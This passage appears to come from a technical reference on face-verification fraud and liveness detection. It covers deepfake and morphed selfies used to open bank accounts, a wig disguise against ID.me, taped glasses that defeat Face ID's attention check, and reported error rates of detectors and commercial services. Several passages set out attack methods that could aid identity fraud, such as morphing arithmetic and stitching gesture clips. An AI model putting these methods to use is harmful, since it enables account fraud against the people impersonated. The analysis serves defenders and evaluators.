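Published accounts of the method differ. DutchNews.nl reports that the man used doctored images of his own face. Drimble's *Man opende 47 bankrekeningen bij ABN Amro met deepfake-foto\`s van slachtoffers* (2026), which summarises the newspaper De Stentor, refers to edited photos of the victims. Patishman's *The ABN AMRO Bank Case* (2026) says the man altered the selfies to resemble the passport photos. All three could describe the same blended picture. Ubiqu's *John Erik Setsaas*, an interview with a digital identity specialist, describes selfie videos, which would have been harder to make.

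If he altered only the selfie, the document photo did show the named person, and the bank failed to notice that the selfie was fake. If he altered the portrait on the document, the reference was false, so his own live, unaltered face could have matched it, and even perfect liveness detection would have let him through. Most of the accounts suggest that he altered the selfie.

It's also unclear whether the bank checked for a live person. iProov blames the absence of advanced liveness detection, but acknowledges that public reports don't establish whether he uploaded the pictures or injected them. Patishman notes that ABN AMRO hasn't disclosed its checks and calls his own explanation a likely reconstruction. iProov and the company Patishman writes for both sell identity checks, so neither source is neutral about what the bank lacked.

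It is also unclear whether the selfie that exposed him fooled the matcher. According to Brightside's *Deepfake Bank Fraud*, the picture contained enough of the woman's features to fool the software, and a human reviewer caught it. That is plausible, because face-swapping software often changes the eyes, nose and mouth but leaves the hair and the outline of the head, which a matcher mostly crops away. But DutchNews.nl doesn't report that the software had accepted this application, so the matcher may have worked correctly.

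In April 2025, Hong Kong police arrested eight people who had used 21 stolen identity cards in 44 applications for bank accounts, about 30 of them successful. iProov reports that the group merged their own faces onto the photos on the cards.

### Wigs and forged licences

During the COVID-19 pandemic, Eric Jaklitsch of New Jersey claimed unemployment benefits from California in other people's names. The state relied on ID.me, which checks identities for government agencies by comparing a selfie with a document. Jaklitsch could pass this check without altering his selfies digitally. Prosecutors said he used a large, curly orange wig to verify fake driving licences from several states and obtained $900,000, according to The Daily Beast.

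FindBiometrics' *California Identity System Failed to Recognize Fraudster in a Wig* reports at least 78 false claims, of which the state granted roughly 68, a success rate of about 87%. The granted claims averaged about $13,000 each. A federal court sentenced the fraudster to six years and nine months in prison, according to *New Jersey Man Sentenced to 6.75 Years in Prison*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Eastern District of California. The sentence also covers a related fraud in New Jersey, so it doesn't reflect only the fraud involving the face check.

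The headline about failing to recognise him is misleading because he wore the wigs in both his selfies and the licence photos, according to the fraud blog Frank on Fraud. The selfie and the licence therefore showed the same living man, and a matcher that accepted the pair was right. The check on the licence failed to catch that it carried a stranger's name beside his face.

He wore a puffy wig and a beard whatever the victim's age or sex, so he can't have been trying to look like each victim. He may have worn the disguise to stop anyone from linking the claims to him or to each other. If so, he was concealing his own identity to help him make a false enrolment.

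Forged documents are easy to get. In August 2025, Dutch police and the FBI took down VerifTools, a website that supplied them, and found 915,655 fake IDs on its servers, according to Help Net Security's *Seized VerifTools servers expose 915,655 fake IDs, 8 arrested*. It is unknown how many would have passed a bank's document check.

### One photograph that matches two people

Morphing blends photographs of two people into one picture that resembles both. If the blend becomes the reference photo, the matcher may accept either person.

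The vectors show why this can work. Let *a* and *b* be the vectors of the two people's photographs, each of length one, and suppose that the blended picture produces a vector *m* exactly halfway between them. Then

$$\cos(m,a)=\cos(m,b)=\sqrt{\frac{1+\cos(a,b)}{2}}$$

In the invented example from the first section, two strangers score 0.05 against each other and the threshold is 0.40. The blend scores about 0.72 against each of the original photographs. A new photograph of either person taken at the terminal will score lower, just as the genuine customer scored only 0.62 against their old picture. If whatever lowers the score is unrelated to the other person's face, the new photograph scores about 0.62 × 0.72, or 0.45, against the blend, which is above the threshold, so both people pass.

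A threshold of 0.50 would reject them both, but would also turn away more honest customers. A more accurate matcher doesn't necessarily help. With the improved one described earlier, the customer scores 0.80 and the threshold is 0.55, but each person now scores about 0.58 against the blend and still passes. These figures only illustrate the principle, because real blends are rarely exactly halfway between two faces, and poorly made ones leave visible traces.

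Morphing is most dangerous in a passport. If applicants supply their own photographs, one person can submit a blend of their face and an accomplice's. The blend looks enough like the applicant for an official to accept it, and the state then issues a genuine passport that both people can use until it expires. The simplest remedy is for the passport office to take the photograph itself.

Patishman also uses the word "morphing" for the doctored selfies at ABN AMRO, where the blend would have been the new image instead of the reference. If the man made each selfie from the document photo itself, it could match that photo better than a selfie of the document's real owner. In the example above, the blend would score about 0.72 against the document photo, while an undoctored selfie the owner took years later would score only 0.62.

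### A sleeping owner

When someone holds a phone up to its sleeping owner, the face matches the owner's enrolled face. A check for photographs and masks won't detect the attack, because the face is real and the owner is alive. To protect against this, Face ID normally also checks for attention, meaning that the user's eyes are open and directed at the phone.

*Biometric Authentication Under Threat* (Chen, Ma and Ma, 2019) describes how three researchers at a Tencent security laboratory defeated that check with ordinary glasses and tape. They found that when a user wore glasses, Face ID stopped measuring depth around the eyes and relied on a simple pattern of light and dark in the infrared image, which they imitated with the tape. In their demonstration, they put the glasses on a sleeping victim, unlocked the victim's phone and transferred money through a payment app.

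With these glasses, the matcher recognised the owner correctly, whereas the optimised glasses described earlier changed whose face it recognised. These glasses also did not have to be tailored to a particular victim.

The weakness arose because Apple wanted people to be able to unlock their phones in sunglasses, which make the eyes harder to see, so the system required less evidence when it detected glasses. An attacker can exploit this by bringing a pair. Chen and colleagues argue that the problem is general, because developers relax liveness detection for difficult conditions and attackers then create those conditions on purpose. They recommended that the phone also examine the texture and depth of the eyes when the user wears glasses.

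Their paper doesn't give a success rate or say how many phones they tried. A staged demonstration can't show how often thieves rob sleeping people this way. A real thief would need to be in the room with the phone and a victim who didn't wake up, so the thief seems more likely to be a partner or flatmate than a stranger.

An attention check can't detect coercion, because somebody under threat will look at the phone and, if told to, press a button to confirm. It can't detect deception either. In the bank-helpdesk fraud that used the ABN AMRO accounts, the victim is the genuine customer, who is awake and means to make the transfer but believes a lie about the reason for it. A face check before that transfer would correctly accept the customer.

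### Identical twins

An identical twin passes the liveness and attention checks without faking anything. The twin also genuinely consents, but is the wrong person, so the system relies on the matcher alone to tell the two apart.

Suppose that the customer's scores vary from day to day around an average of 0.62, and the twin's around 0.55. If both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.08, the operator has these choices:

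| Threshold | Customer accepted | Twin accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 99.7% | 97% |
| 0.55 | 81% | 50% |
| 0.62 | 50% | 19% |

No threshold setting works well, so the operator would need a matcher that separates the two average scores further, or another kind of evidence. If the twins' images differed no more than two images of the same person do, even the best possible matcher would do no better than chance at telling them apart.

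A system's false match rate barely reflects the risk that it will mistake a customer's identical twin for the customer. If a million customers are enrolled, each has 999,999 possible impostors, and usually at most one of them is an identical twin. If the matcher accepted that twin every time, the customer's false match rate would rise by only about one in a million. The rate across all customers would rise much less, since most people have no identical twin. But for a customer who has one, the risk from that twin could be close to 100%.

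### Reading the document's chip

Many identity documents contain a chip that holds the owner's portrait and personal details, digitally signed by the issuing state. An app can read the chip, verify the signature and compare the selfie with the stored portrait rather than with a photo of the printed page. A forger who prints a new face on a card can't produce a valid signature for it.

In *Providing your ID*, ABN AMRO now tells existing customers to scan the document, scan its chip and take a selfie. A passport copy sent to a fake landlord has no chip, so a compulsory chip scan should have stopped any application that relied on a copy alone. Either the bank didn't require a chip scan for new accounts in 2025, or it accepted some applications without one.

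Such exceptions are a common weakness. Dutch driving licences have had a chip only since 2016, according to the bank, and chips can also break. Keesing Technologies' *Beyond frictionless KYC* describes fraudsters who bypass the chip by relying on the service to switch to a weaker check when it can't read one. It recommends treating an unreadable chip as a reason for closer inspection.

Reading the chip shows that the state issued the data, but not that the person holding the passport is its owner. A thief with a stolen passport still has to pass the face comparison, and a doctored selfie might do that. The chip also does not help against a morph in a genuine passport, because the state has signed the blended portrait. Keesing, whose business is document security, wants banks to inspect the original document in person before they open an account. That would make doctored selfies and copied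 passports much harder to use, but customers would lose much of the convenience of applying by phone.

### Searching for one face under many names

A false application can look convincing on its own, but dozens from the same person should share some details. Frank on Fraud reports that Jaklitsch reused selfies and phone numbers, and had the payment cards sent to one address. Patishman recommends looking for the same face, device or pattern of behaviour under different names.

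For faces, this means a one-to-many search at enrolment, which blending doesn't necessarily defeat. If a man submits two selfies, each an equal blend of his face and a different victim's, they score about 0.55 against each other in the idealised example, far above the 0.05 expected of strangers, because they share his features. The less of his own face he leaves in the selfies, the weaker this link becomes, and it disappears if he replaces his features entirely.

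Checking new applicants' faces against those of existing customers can produce many false alarms. Keesing cites the governor of the Bank of Italy, who estimated that about 250 of 500,000 new accounts opened online were fake, or one in 2,000. If a bank compared 500,000 applicants with a million existing customers, a false match rate of one in a million would produce about 500,000 false matches. A rate of one in a billion would produce about 500, which staff could review, but a threshold that strict might also miss blended selfies. Honest twins would still match at any useful threshold.

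Searching for reused devices avoids some of these errors, but the World Economic Forum describes organised criminal groups that change or simulate devices and disguise their network addresses so that their applications don't appear connected. The Forum advises banks to combine evidence from several channels.

### Second factors and transaction limits

A second factor can help when a genuine face is used without consent, but how much depends on the factor. Requiring the owner's phone adds no protection if it is lying beside the sleeping owner. A PIN adds a good deal of protection, because a thief can't get it from the sleeping owner's face and a twin doesn't automatically know it. However, a victim who is coerced or deceived may also give up the PIN.

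Enrolment can use a second factor too. When ABN AMRO introduced sign-up by selfie, it also asked for a one-cent payment, according to Biometric Update's *ABN Amro banking customers can confirm ID with a selfie*. If the bank checks that the money comes from an account in the applicant's name, a thief needs more than a document and a face. But this check relies on the bank that holds that account having verified the customer's identity, so a thief who has opened one false account could use it to open another.

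A transaction limit caps the loss from each account, though it doesn't prevent fraud. ABN AMRO recommends a daily limit in its general advice to the public, *One in four Dutch people think they have nothing worth taking*. With a limit of €1,000, someone who robs a sleeping owner can take €1,000 before midnight and perhaps another €1,000 just after. The limit does less against false enrolment, because the fraudster can open more accounts. At the same limit, 46 accounts could together pay out €46,000 a day. A bank therefore also needs to limit or delay payments from new accounts until it has had time to compare the accounts.

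## How liveness detection works and where it fails

Liveness detection should reject a copy of the customer's face, however well it matches. It comes before transaction limits, which reduce the damage after a face check has failed. Each liveness detection method looks for a physical property that living faces have and copies usually lack, so an attacker only has to reproduce that one property to fool it.

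### What each method measures

Passive methods require nothing of the user except to look at the camera. Many examine fine texture, because skin has pores and small highlights, while a print consists of ink dots and a screen is a grid of pixels. The screen's grid may be too fine for a camera to record clearly, but the camera's sensor is also a grid, and the two can interfere. If the screen's pixels land on the sensor at a spacing of *p*₁ and the sensor's own spacing is *p*₂, the picture contains ripples at a spacing of

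$$P=\frac{p_1\,p_2}{|p_1-p_2|}$$

With spacings of 1.00 and 1.05, the ripples are 21 units apart, wide enough for software to detect. A small change in distance alters the spacing *p*₁ and therefore the ripples, so developers train a network on many examples instead of writing a program to find one pattern. An attacker needs a picture without such marks to pass, and an injected video has none. For injected video, a detector can only look for traces of the software that made the face, such as a seam where the new face joins the old head.

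Even an ordinary camera can detect depth from motion. Suppose a cheek is 300 mm from a camera with a focal length of 600 pixels, and the tip of the nose is 25 mm closer. If the head moves 20 mm sideways, the cheek shifts by 40 pixels in the image and the nose by 43.6. If a photograph facing the camera moves the same distance, both shift by 40. A mask passes this test because its nose is also closer to the camera than its cheek. A replayed video can pass too, because it shows the movement of a real head.

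Each heartbeat also changes the colour of the skin slightly, because blood absorbs light. Suppose the change is 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 255, while random noise in each pixel is about 4. Averaging 10,000 skin pixels cuts the noise to 4/√10,000, or 0.04, which is low enough to measure the pulse. Measuring its rate precisely takes time, because a recording of *T* seconds can separate rhythms only if they differ by at least about 1/*T* cycles per second. That is 30 beats a minute for a two-second recording and 6 for a ten-second one.

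Some liveness detectors look for the slight colour changes that a pulse causes in skin. A printed photograph lacks these changes and a mask hides them, but a good video of the victim may preserve them, and a live face swap might carry over those of the person operating it. *Robust Face Liveness Detection for Biometric Authentication using Single Image* (Raha and Chae, 2025) cites a 2018 system that combined pulse with estimated depth. On datasets it had not trained on, the average of the share of attacks it missed and the share of genuine users it rejected was about 28%.

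Active methods make the user or the device do something unpredictable. If an app requests four gestures from a set of ten, in random order and with repeats allowed, there are 10,000 possible sequences, so a single recording will almost certainly show the wrong one. But an attacker with ten short clips, one per gesture, can assemble any sequence, so the app also needs to check that the frames join smoothly. With a live face swap, the attacker performs the gestures and the software transfers them to the victim's face.

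The phone can also flash a random sequence of colours at the user and check that the face reflects them. The brightness of a point on the face is roughly

$$I=\rho\,(A+gF)$$

where *ρ* is the share of light that the skin reflects, *A* is the light in the room, *F* is the light from the phone's screen, and *g* depends on how far the point is from the screen and which way it faces. If the screen changes from *F*₁ to *F*₂ while the room stays the same, the difference between the two pictures is *ρg*(*F*₁ − *F*₂). The room light cancels out, and what remains depends on the shape of the face. A flat photograph produces too even a change, and an old video doesn't follow the colours at all.

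A mask has the right shape and reflects the flashes at the right moments. A live face swap has to recolour the victim's face in time, although it may pick up some of the tint from the attacker's own face. The check also works poorly in sunlight, where the screen adds little to *A*. WeChat used such a check, and it failed when researchers made the colour sequence predictable.

### How a classifier learns the printer instead of the person

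Developers usually train a passive detector on two sets of pictures, one of genuine users and one of attacks. Lorenz, George and Marcel (2026), in *Foundation Models for Face Presentation Attack Detection*, used a particularly simple version. A large network, already trained on general images, turns each cropped face into a vector *h*. The researchers left this network unchanged and trained only a final layer, with weights *w* and a constant *b*, to estimate the probability that the picture is genuine:

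$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

Each training picture has a label *y*, which is 1 for a genuine user and 0 for an attack. Training adjusts *w* and *b* to reduce

$$L=-\big[\,y\log p+(1-y)\log(1-p)\,\big]$$

which is small when *p* is close to the label. The researchers then chose a threshold on separate pictures, at the point where the two kinds of error were equally common, and kept it for the final test.

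The model can reduce *L* by using any visible difference between the two sets of pictures, including differences that come from the equipment, because nothing in the formula is specific to liveness.

In an invented example, all the attack pictures come from one printer that leaves faint bands. The bands appear in 99% of the attack pictures and, by chance, in 1% of the genuine ones. A better clue, the absence of the skin's natural shine, appears in 80% of attack pictures and 20% of genuine ones. If the clues are independent, the best classifier adds the logarithms of their likelihood ratios. The bands count ln(0.99/0.01), or 4.6, towards "attack", and their absence counts 4.6 towards "genuine". Missing shine counts only ln(0.80/0.20), or 1.4, towards "attack".

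This classifier is right about 99% of the time on pictures like its training pictures. But if a thief uses a printer that leaves no bands, the evidence favours "genuine" by 3.2 in log-odds even when the shine is missing, and the classifier puts the chance of an attack at about 4%. A more powerful network might only get better at finding the bands. Detectors of AI-generated faces can fail in the same way if they learn to spot one program's blending errors.

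Raha and Chae of Rakuten built a detector that uses such marks on purpose. They included extra background around many faces because a live user normally has a room behind them, while an attack shows paper or a screen. Their best average error was 2.7%, but they tested the detector on pictures from their own dataset of 60 people, filmed indoors with one model of tablet. An attacker could remove the clue by filling the frame with a picture of an ordinary room.

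The dataset may also contain an unintended clue about which faces are genuine. It includes some genuine users filmed from 8 to 9 inches away but no attacks filmed from closer than 23 inches. A face that close to a lens looks distorted, with a larger nose, so the network could have learned to classify distorted faces as genuine. The network also shrinks each picture to 32 by 32 pixels, which removes most fine detail, such as pores and print dots, and makes it more likely to rely on coarse features such as this distortion.

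### From familiar datasets to unfamiliar ones

*Deep Learning Models for Robust Facial Liveness Detection* (Kuznetsov, Frontoni and colleagues, 2025) reports an average accuracy of 99.9%. The researchers combined five datasets of prints, screen replays and masks, trained on 80% of the pictures and tested on the rest. On the combined test of 2,620 pictures, their best network accepted four attacks as genuine and made no other errors.

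The test pictures were new, but they were made with much of the same equipment as the training pictures. One of the datasets contains only six silicone masks, all in front of the same green background. Another contains prints from a single black-and-white printer. Kuznetsov and colleagues write that no person appeared in both training and testing, but for the datasets of still images they describe only a check that no picture appeared twice. If that was the only check, the network could have been trained on one picture of a print and tested on another picture of the same print.

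The team also trained networks on one dataset at a time. These averaged 99% accuracy on the dataset they were trained on and 52% on the others. About half the pictures were attacks, so guessing would have scored about 50%. Kuznetsov and colleagues describe the combined training as a solution to this problem, but every picture in the 99.9% result came from a dataset the network had trained on. The result shows that one network can learn the marks of five datasets at once, but not how it would perform on a sixth.

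Three experiments from 2026 come closer to answering that. Lorenz and colleagues tested 24 general-purpose networks and two specialised ones on four older datasets of prints and replays. *Context-Predictive Low-Rank Adaptation for Face Presentation Attack Detection* (Yusuf, Ibrahim and colleagues) used the same four datasets but adapted a general-purpose network more thoroughly, partly by training it to predict hidden areas of the face from visible ones. *Primitive-Driven Compositional Forensic Visual Prompting for Open-World Face Anti-Spoofing* (Jiang, Li and colleagues) trained on prints and replays and tested on datasets that also contain masks, make-up and glasses.

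| Experiment | Trained on | Tested on | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuznetsov and colleagues | Five datasets | The same five | 0.1% |
| Kuznetsov and colleagues | One dataset | Others | 47.7% |
| Lorenz and colleagues, best network on familiar data | One dataset | The same one | 1.6% |
| Lorenz and colleagues, same network | One dataset | The other three | 32.0% |
| Yusuf and colleagues | One dataset | The other three | 11.4% |
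| Yusuf and colleagues | Three datasets | The fourth | 3.7% |
| Jiang and colleagues | One dataset of prints and replays | A dataset with 14 attack types | 22.3% |

One specialised detector that Lorenz and colleagues tested made no errors on its own dataset, but its average error rates on the other three ranged from 47% to 61%. An error rate above 50% is worse than guessing, so some feature that marked attacks in the first dataset must have been common among genuine users in another.

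Yusuf and colleagues show that this gap can shrink a great deal. Better adaptation helped even with one training dataset, and more varied training data helped further. Adding a large fourth dataset to the three training datasets reduced the average error to 2.35%. However, the four older datasets contain mainly prints and replays, so these figures measure how well a detector handles new cameras, printers and rooms, but not new kinds of attack.

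New kinds of attack remain much harder to detect. Jiang and colleagues report an average error of 22.3%, the lowest among the 16 methods they compared. The next best had 31.6%. If its two error rates were equal, a detector at 22% would miss more than one attack in five and turn away more than one customer in five. The average error depended heavily on the training data, and was 10% with one dataset and 29% with another.

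Yusuf and colleagues also tested unseen attack types, on the same dataset of 14 attack types, and had an average error of only 3.4%. But they withheld one type at a time, so the network had already trained on the other types in that dataset. Jiang and colleagues tested their network on unfamiliar attacks and an unfamiliar dataset at the same time. A bank facing a new kind of fraud is probably somewhere between these two cases, since it can train on pictures from its own app but doesn't know what the next attack will look like.

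### "Seeing is Living?" and the services of 2022

In *Seeing is Living?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2022) tested commercial services instead of datasets, using six large Chinese providers that they did not name. They made fake pictures and videos from a single photograph of each victim, either by swapping the victim's face onto another person or by animating the photograph. A fake succeeded only if it passed liveness detection, face matching and any separate check for deepfakes.

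| Type of check | Success of the best fakes |
|---|---|
| Still picture | 56% and 78% at two providers, over 95% at two others |
| Silent video | Over 40% at all five providers that offered it, over 90% at one |
| Reading digits aloud | Over 60% at one provider |
| Requested gestures | Up to 80% |

Random digits and gestures added little security. One provider advertised a check that the user's lips matched the spoken digits, but it accepted videos in which the lips didn't move at all. Another provider did check the lips and rejected every fake at first, but it was vulnerable to footage with the right lip movements. Asking for more digits didn't help. None of the services that requested gestures checked whether each frame followed from the one before, so the team could use prerecorded clips.

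The services also rejected many genuine recordings. One accepted only 25% of genuine silent videos, and its deepfake check passed about 60% of the fakes made with one method but only 37% of the real videos. Another provider's liveness check accepted 78% of women's genuine videos and 46% of men's. The genuine videos came from a research dataset, so customers who follow an app's instructions may well be accepted more often. Even so, a check that passes a higher share of fakes than of real videos is evidently responding to something other than whether a video is real.

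Outside China, the fakes succeeded 82% to 84% of the time against a German provider, 90% against a French one and 52% against a Korean one. The German provider had passed tests under the ISO standard for presentation attacks, which doesn't cover injected video. The team also fooled four Chinese apps, including an airline's and a city government's, using volunteers' accounts.

By contrast, ordinary photographs and replays posed hardly any threat to the six providers, which had prepared for these familiar attacks but were vulnerable to the newer one. The providers confirmed the findings, and one announced work on deepfake detection. Face-swapping software has changed too, so these rates don't describe any service on sale today.

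### The Brno experiment

A gesture that a live face swap can copy might still be useful if copying it damages the fake. A team at Brno University of Technology tested this idea in *Not All Challenges Are Equal* (Firc, Drtil and colleagues, October 2026). They recorded six volunteers, three men and three women, in 108 sessions, with six genuine sessions and 12 attacks per volunteer. Half the attacks used DeepFaceLive and half used FaceFusion, both live face-swapping tools, and together they impersonated 24 people. The team fed the altered video into the system through a virtual camera.

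In every session, the person first held still for two seconds. The system then prompted them to do five to nine actions in random order, such as turning the head, smiling, covering part of the face with a hand, or doing two of these at once. A published deepfake detector, which had not been trained on either tool, scored the video for signs of forgery.

The team measured how well the scores separated attacks from genuine sessions with the AUC, or area under the curve. The curve plots the share of attacks caught against the share of genuine users wrongly flagged, at every possible threshold. The area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen genuine session:

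$$\text{AUC}=\Pr\big[S_{\text{attack}}>S_{\text{genuine}}\big]$$

with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 means that the scores are useless, and 1 means that every attack scores above every genuine session.

The AUC was 0.878 while the volunteers held still and 0.988 when averaged across the gestures. Pairing each of the 72 attacks with each of the 36 genuine sessions gives 2,592 pairs, and the number ranked in the wrong order fell from about 316 to about 31. The 95% interval for the improvement in AUC runs from 0.032 to 0.161. No single volunteer accounts for the improvement, since the AUC with gestures stayed between 0.983 and 0.998 when the team left out each person in turn.

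Part of the improvement may come from the extra footage. The still score used two seconds of video, while the gesture score averaged at least five separate actions, and averaging reduces random error whatever the user is doing. A comparison with an equally long recording of people holding still would separate the two effects, but the team didn't make one. The results for single types of gesture are less impressive:

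| Action | AUC, DeepFaceLive | AUC, FaceFusion |
|---|---|---|
| Holding still | 0.847 | 0.910 |
| Changing expression | 0.871 | 0.924 |
| Turning or leaning the head | 0.927 | 0.943 |
| Covering part of the face | 0.882 | 0.840 |
| Combined actions | 0.932 | 0.867 |

Only one of the eight differences from holding still has a 95% interval that excludes zero. The detector did worse against FaceFusion when the volunteers covered part of their faces than when they held still. FaceFusion was running with a feature that keeps a hand visible in front of the swapped face, which may explain the result, but the team didn't test it without that feature. If the eight comparisons were independent, there would also be about a 34% chance of at least one such result by luck alone. Still, the result is a reason not to choose gestures by intuition, since a hand over the face seems an obvious way to expose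 a fake.

Covering the face slowed the attackers down. The median time to complete an action was 3.1 seconds in genuine sessions, 4.0 with DeepFaceLive and 3.6 with FaceFusion. Completion time alone distinguished genuine sessions from attacks with a per-session AUC of 0.732, and it worked best when the volunteers covered their faces. Much of the delay could come from the software and the virtual camera, so a faster computer might remove it.

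The complete system combined several detectors and required the user to finish every action in time. It missed two of 72 attacks (an APCER of 2.8%) and rejected four of 36 genuine sessions (a BPCER of 11.1%). Even if the sessions were independent, samples this small would be compatible with a true APCER from about 0.3% to 10% and a true BPCER from about 3% to 26%. The uncertainty is greater still because the sessions came from only six people, all from one broad ethnic group.

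The team also excluded sessions that ran out of time and didn't record how many. Counting them as rejections could have raised the BPCER and lowered the APCER. Rejecting one genuine customer in nine would already be a serious problem for a bank. The experiment supports using gestures together with a forgery detector, but it is too small to predict either error rate in a real service or to rank the gestures.

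### Comparing the video with the registered image

A bank usually has something that a general deepfake detector lacks, namely a picture of the person the applicant claims to be. Amada and colleagues propose using it for more than matching. Let *f* be the part of the matcher that turns a picture into a vector, *x*ₜ the video frame at time *t*, and *r* the registered image. Their detector calculates two series of differences:

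$$d_t=f(x_t)-f(r),\qquad e_t=f(x_{t+1})-f(x_t)$$

The first series compares each frame with the registered image, and the second compares each frame with the next. In a genuine video, the vectors change as the light and the angle of the head change. In a fake, the identity itself may fluctuate from frame to frame, even if every frame is close enough to the registered image to pass the matcher. A second network takes both series as input and learns to tell genuine videos from fakes.

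The detector had an AUC of about 0.96 on new people from the dataset it was trained on, but 0.76, 0.85 and 0.80 on three other datasets. A rival method that examines single frames and doesn't use a registered image did better on the first two and equally well on the third. The detector did better than the rival on poor pictures. Under heavy blur, its AUC on one of the three datasets fell from 0.76 to about 0.72, while the rival's fell from 0.84 to about 0.55. This difference matters for a bank whose customers use cheap phones in bad light.

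Adding the registered image raised the AUC on the familiar dataset only from 0.942 to 0.954. The choice of matcher mattered more. On one unfamiliar dataset, the AUC was 0.51 with the weakest of three matchers and 0.76 with the strongest, so a more accurate matcher can apparently help another network detect an unstable fake. When the team used frames in random order, results on two of the unfamiliar datasets rose to 0.94 and 0.91. The original version had probably learned temporal patterns specific to its training videos, much as other detectors learn the marks left by a particular printer.

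The method depends on the registered image being genuine, so a bank can't rely on it when a fraudster has altered or forged the identity document. It also depends on fakes remaining unstable, which better software could change. Amada and colleagues took their registered images from other videos of the same person, so their results don't show how well the method would work with a small, ten-year-old passport photograph.

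### A live person with someone else's features

The phones in RealAI's test unlocked for a living person who was wearing a print of the owner's eyes. If liveness detection only has to establish that a real person is in front of the camera, the phones' check worked. The standards use a broader term, presentation attack detection, which covers any attempt to deceive the system through what its camera records. Under that definition, the check failed.

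People often use the two terms interchangeably, as this reference has done, because for a photograph they give the same answer. They give different answers when a living person supplies only part of what the matcher examines:

| Case | Is a living person at the camera? | Are the matched features that person's own? |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph on a stand | No | No |
| Silicone mask on a wearer | Yes | No |
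| Printed glasses | Yes | Partly |
| Face on a T-shirt | Yes | No |
| Live face swap | Yes, the attacker | No |
| Identical twin | Yes | Yes |

The twin is a problem only for the matcher. In the other cases with a living person, as in the T-shirt attacks, the system has to confirm that the matched features belong to that person. Someone wearing printed glasses can blink, turn their head on request and reflect coloured light from their cheeks. A pulse check might help if it examined each part of the face separately and found a pulse in the cheeks but none around the eyes. Depth and infrared sensors can also show that one area differs from the skin around it.

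Make-up is harder to classify because it lies on living skin and follows its shape. In the most successful test by Jiang and colleagues, error rates were below 3% for most attack types but highest for cosmetic make-up and make-up used to hide one's identity. The dataset labels both as attacks. However, many honest customers at a payment terminal wear cosmetic make-up, and a detector that learned to reject it would reject them too. Whether make-up is an attack can depend on the wearer's intent, which the camera doesn't record.

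An operator can ask customers to remove glasses but can't reasonably ask them to wash off make-up. Much of the protection against make-up attacks therefore has to come from the matcher, which should give a low score to anyone who resembles the victim only where they are wearing make-up.

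## How resistance to deception is tested and measured

Jiang and colleagues' detector made few errors on most types of attack and did worst on make-up. An average over all the types would hide that weakness, which a thief could exploit by wearing make-up. To judge a liveness check, a buyer needs to know its error rate for each type of attack, how many attacks the testers tried, and how much effort they put into them.

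### One error rate for each type of attack

Most laboratories follow ISO/IEC 30107-3, the international standard for testing presentation attack detection. *Presentation Attack Detection* (Busch, 2024), a set of slides by the head of the responsible ISO working group, defines APCER (the rate of missed attacks) for a single "species" of attack, so a laboratory that tests five species reports five rates. A species is a class of copies made by the same method, such as paper prints or silicone masks.

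Suppose that a laboratory shows a system 900 prints and 100 silicone masks, and the system stops every print but misses 40 masks. The average miss rate is 4%, but a thief with a silicone mask gets through 40% of the time. If the laboratory added 1,000 more prints, the average would fall to 2% although the system hadn't changed. In general, if *wᵢ* is the share of test attacks that belong to species *i*,

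$$\sum_i w_i\,\text{APCER}_i\;\le\;\max_i\,\text{APCER}_i$$

The maximum on the right is the better guide to security, because the laboratory sets the shares on the left but an attacker can use any species. The maximum still needs context, since a $4,000 mask threatens most customers less than a sheet of paper does. The standard therefore also considers attack potential, which covers an attacker's knowledge, skill, resources and motivation.

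Busch advises against two popular summaries, the equal error rate and the half-total error rate. The half-total error rate, which researchers often use to compare detectors, is the average of APCER and BPCER (the rate of false alarms on genuine users). A rate of 22% could mean that a detector misses 2% of attacks and rejects 42% of customers, or the reverse. Busch recommends reporting the BPCER at a stated APCER instead. "BPCER20", for example, is the share of genuine users rejected when the system misses one attack in 20.

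Even the rate for one species is approximate. *Presentation Attack Detection for Iris Recognition* (2018), a survey of the same problem in eye scanners, argues that a representative sample of any species is virtually impossible to collect because attackers can prepare their copies in so many ways. It reports that the 2017 edition of the standard recommended counting a species as successful if even one attack got through. That rule is useful alongside the APCER because one success in 1,000 tries is a rate of only 0.1%, but an attacker who succeeded with an unusually good mask may be able to do it again.

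The survey also warns about test pictures that contain clues unrelated to the attack, such as the same background behind every mask. It proposes that testers publish what they did to remove such clues, along with an estimate of any remaining bias.

### The liveness check and the complete system

A laboratory can test the liveness software alone, the software together with the camera and capture process, or the full system including the matcher. ISO's *Information technology — Biometric presentation attack detection* (2017) treats these as separate levels of evaluation, and the same product can get very different results at each.

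If a mask passes the liveness check but the matcher rejects it, the attack counts as missed in a test of the liveness check but not in a test of the full system. The IAPAR, which counts only impersonations that the full system accepts, is closer to what a payment company wants to know, but it depends heavily on how good the laboratory's likenesses are. Suppose a liveness check misses 30% of masks and the matcher accepts 10% of those, because the masks are poor likenesses. The IAPAR is then 3%. If a thief had better masks, and the matcher accepted 90% of those that passed the liveness check, 27% of attempts against the same system would succeed. A buyer who saw only the 3% wouldn't know how little of the protection came from the liveness check.

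A system can also achieve an excellent IAPAR by rejecting nearly everyone. The 2023 edition of the standard therefore added RIAPAR, which is the IAPAR plus the false reject rate at the same threshold. Laboratories must report it, according to the liveness vendor ID R&D. A system that rejects everyone has an IAPAR of 0% and a RIAPAR of 100%. But the sum gives both errors equal weight. A system that accepts 1% of attacks and rejects 9% of customers has the same RIAPAR, 10%, as one that accepts 9% of attacks and rejects 1% of customers, so a bank still needs the two figures separately.

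Even a "full system" in this sense covers only the face decision. The standard excludes overall system security as well as injection attacks, according to ISO (2023). A remote bank check also has to judge an identity document. This can be the weakest part, and a bank with an excellent liveness check could still open accounts on forged documents. In 2025 the US Department of Homeland Security tested commercial products for matching, document checks and liveness detection in separate tracks of its Remote Identity Validation Rally (RIVR). In the matching track, 10 of 16 systems met all the minimum thresholds, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field*, but results in the document track were much worse. Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective* describes one product that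 rejected over 97% of genuine documents and still accepted over 10% of fraudulent ones.

### NIST's baseline from 2023

The largest public comparison of liveness software is now more than three years old. Between January and February 2023, developers sent NIST the 82 algorithms that Ngan and colleagues tested. The algorithms came from 45 developers, and the team ran them on about 20,000 attacks and 21,000 genuine presentations, nearly all still pictures. The best results against impersonation were:

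| Type of attack | Attacks missed when 1% of genuine users fail | Genuine users who fail when 1% of attacks get through |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph or screen | 0% | 0.01% |
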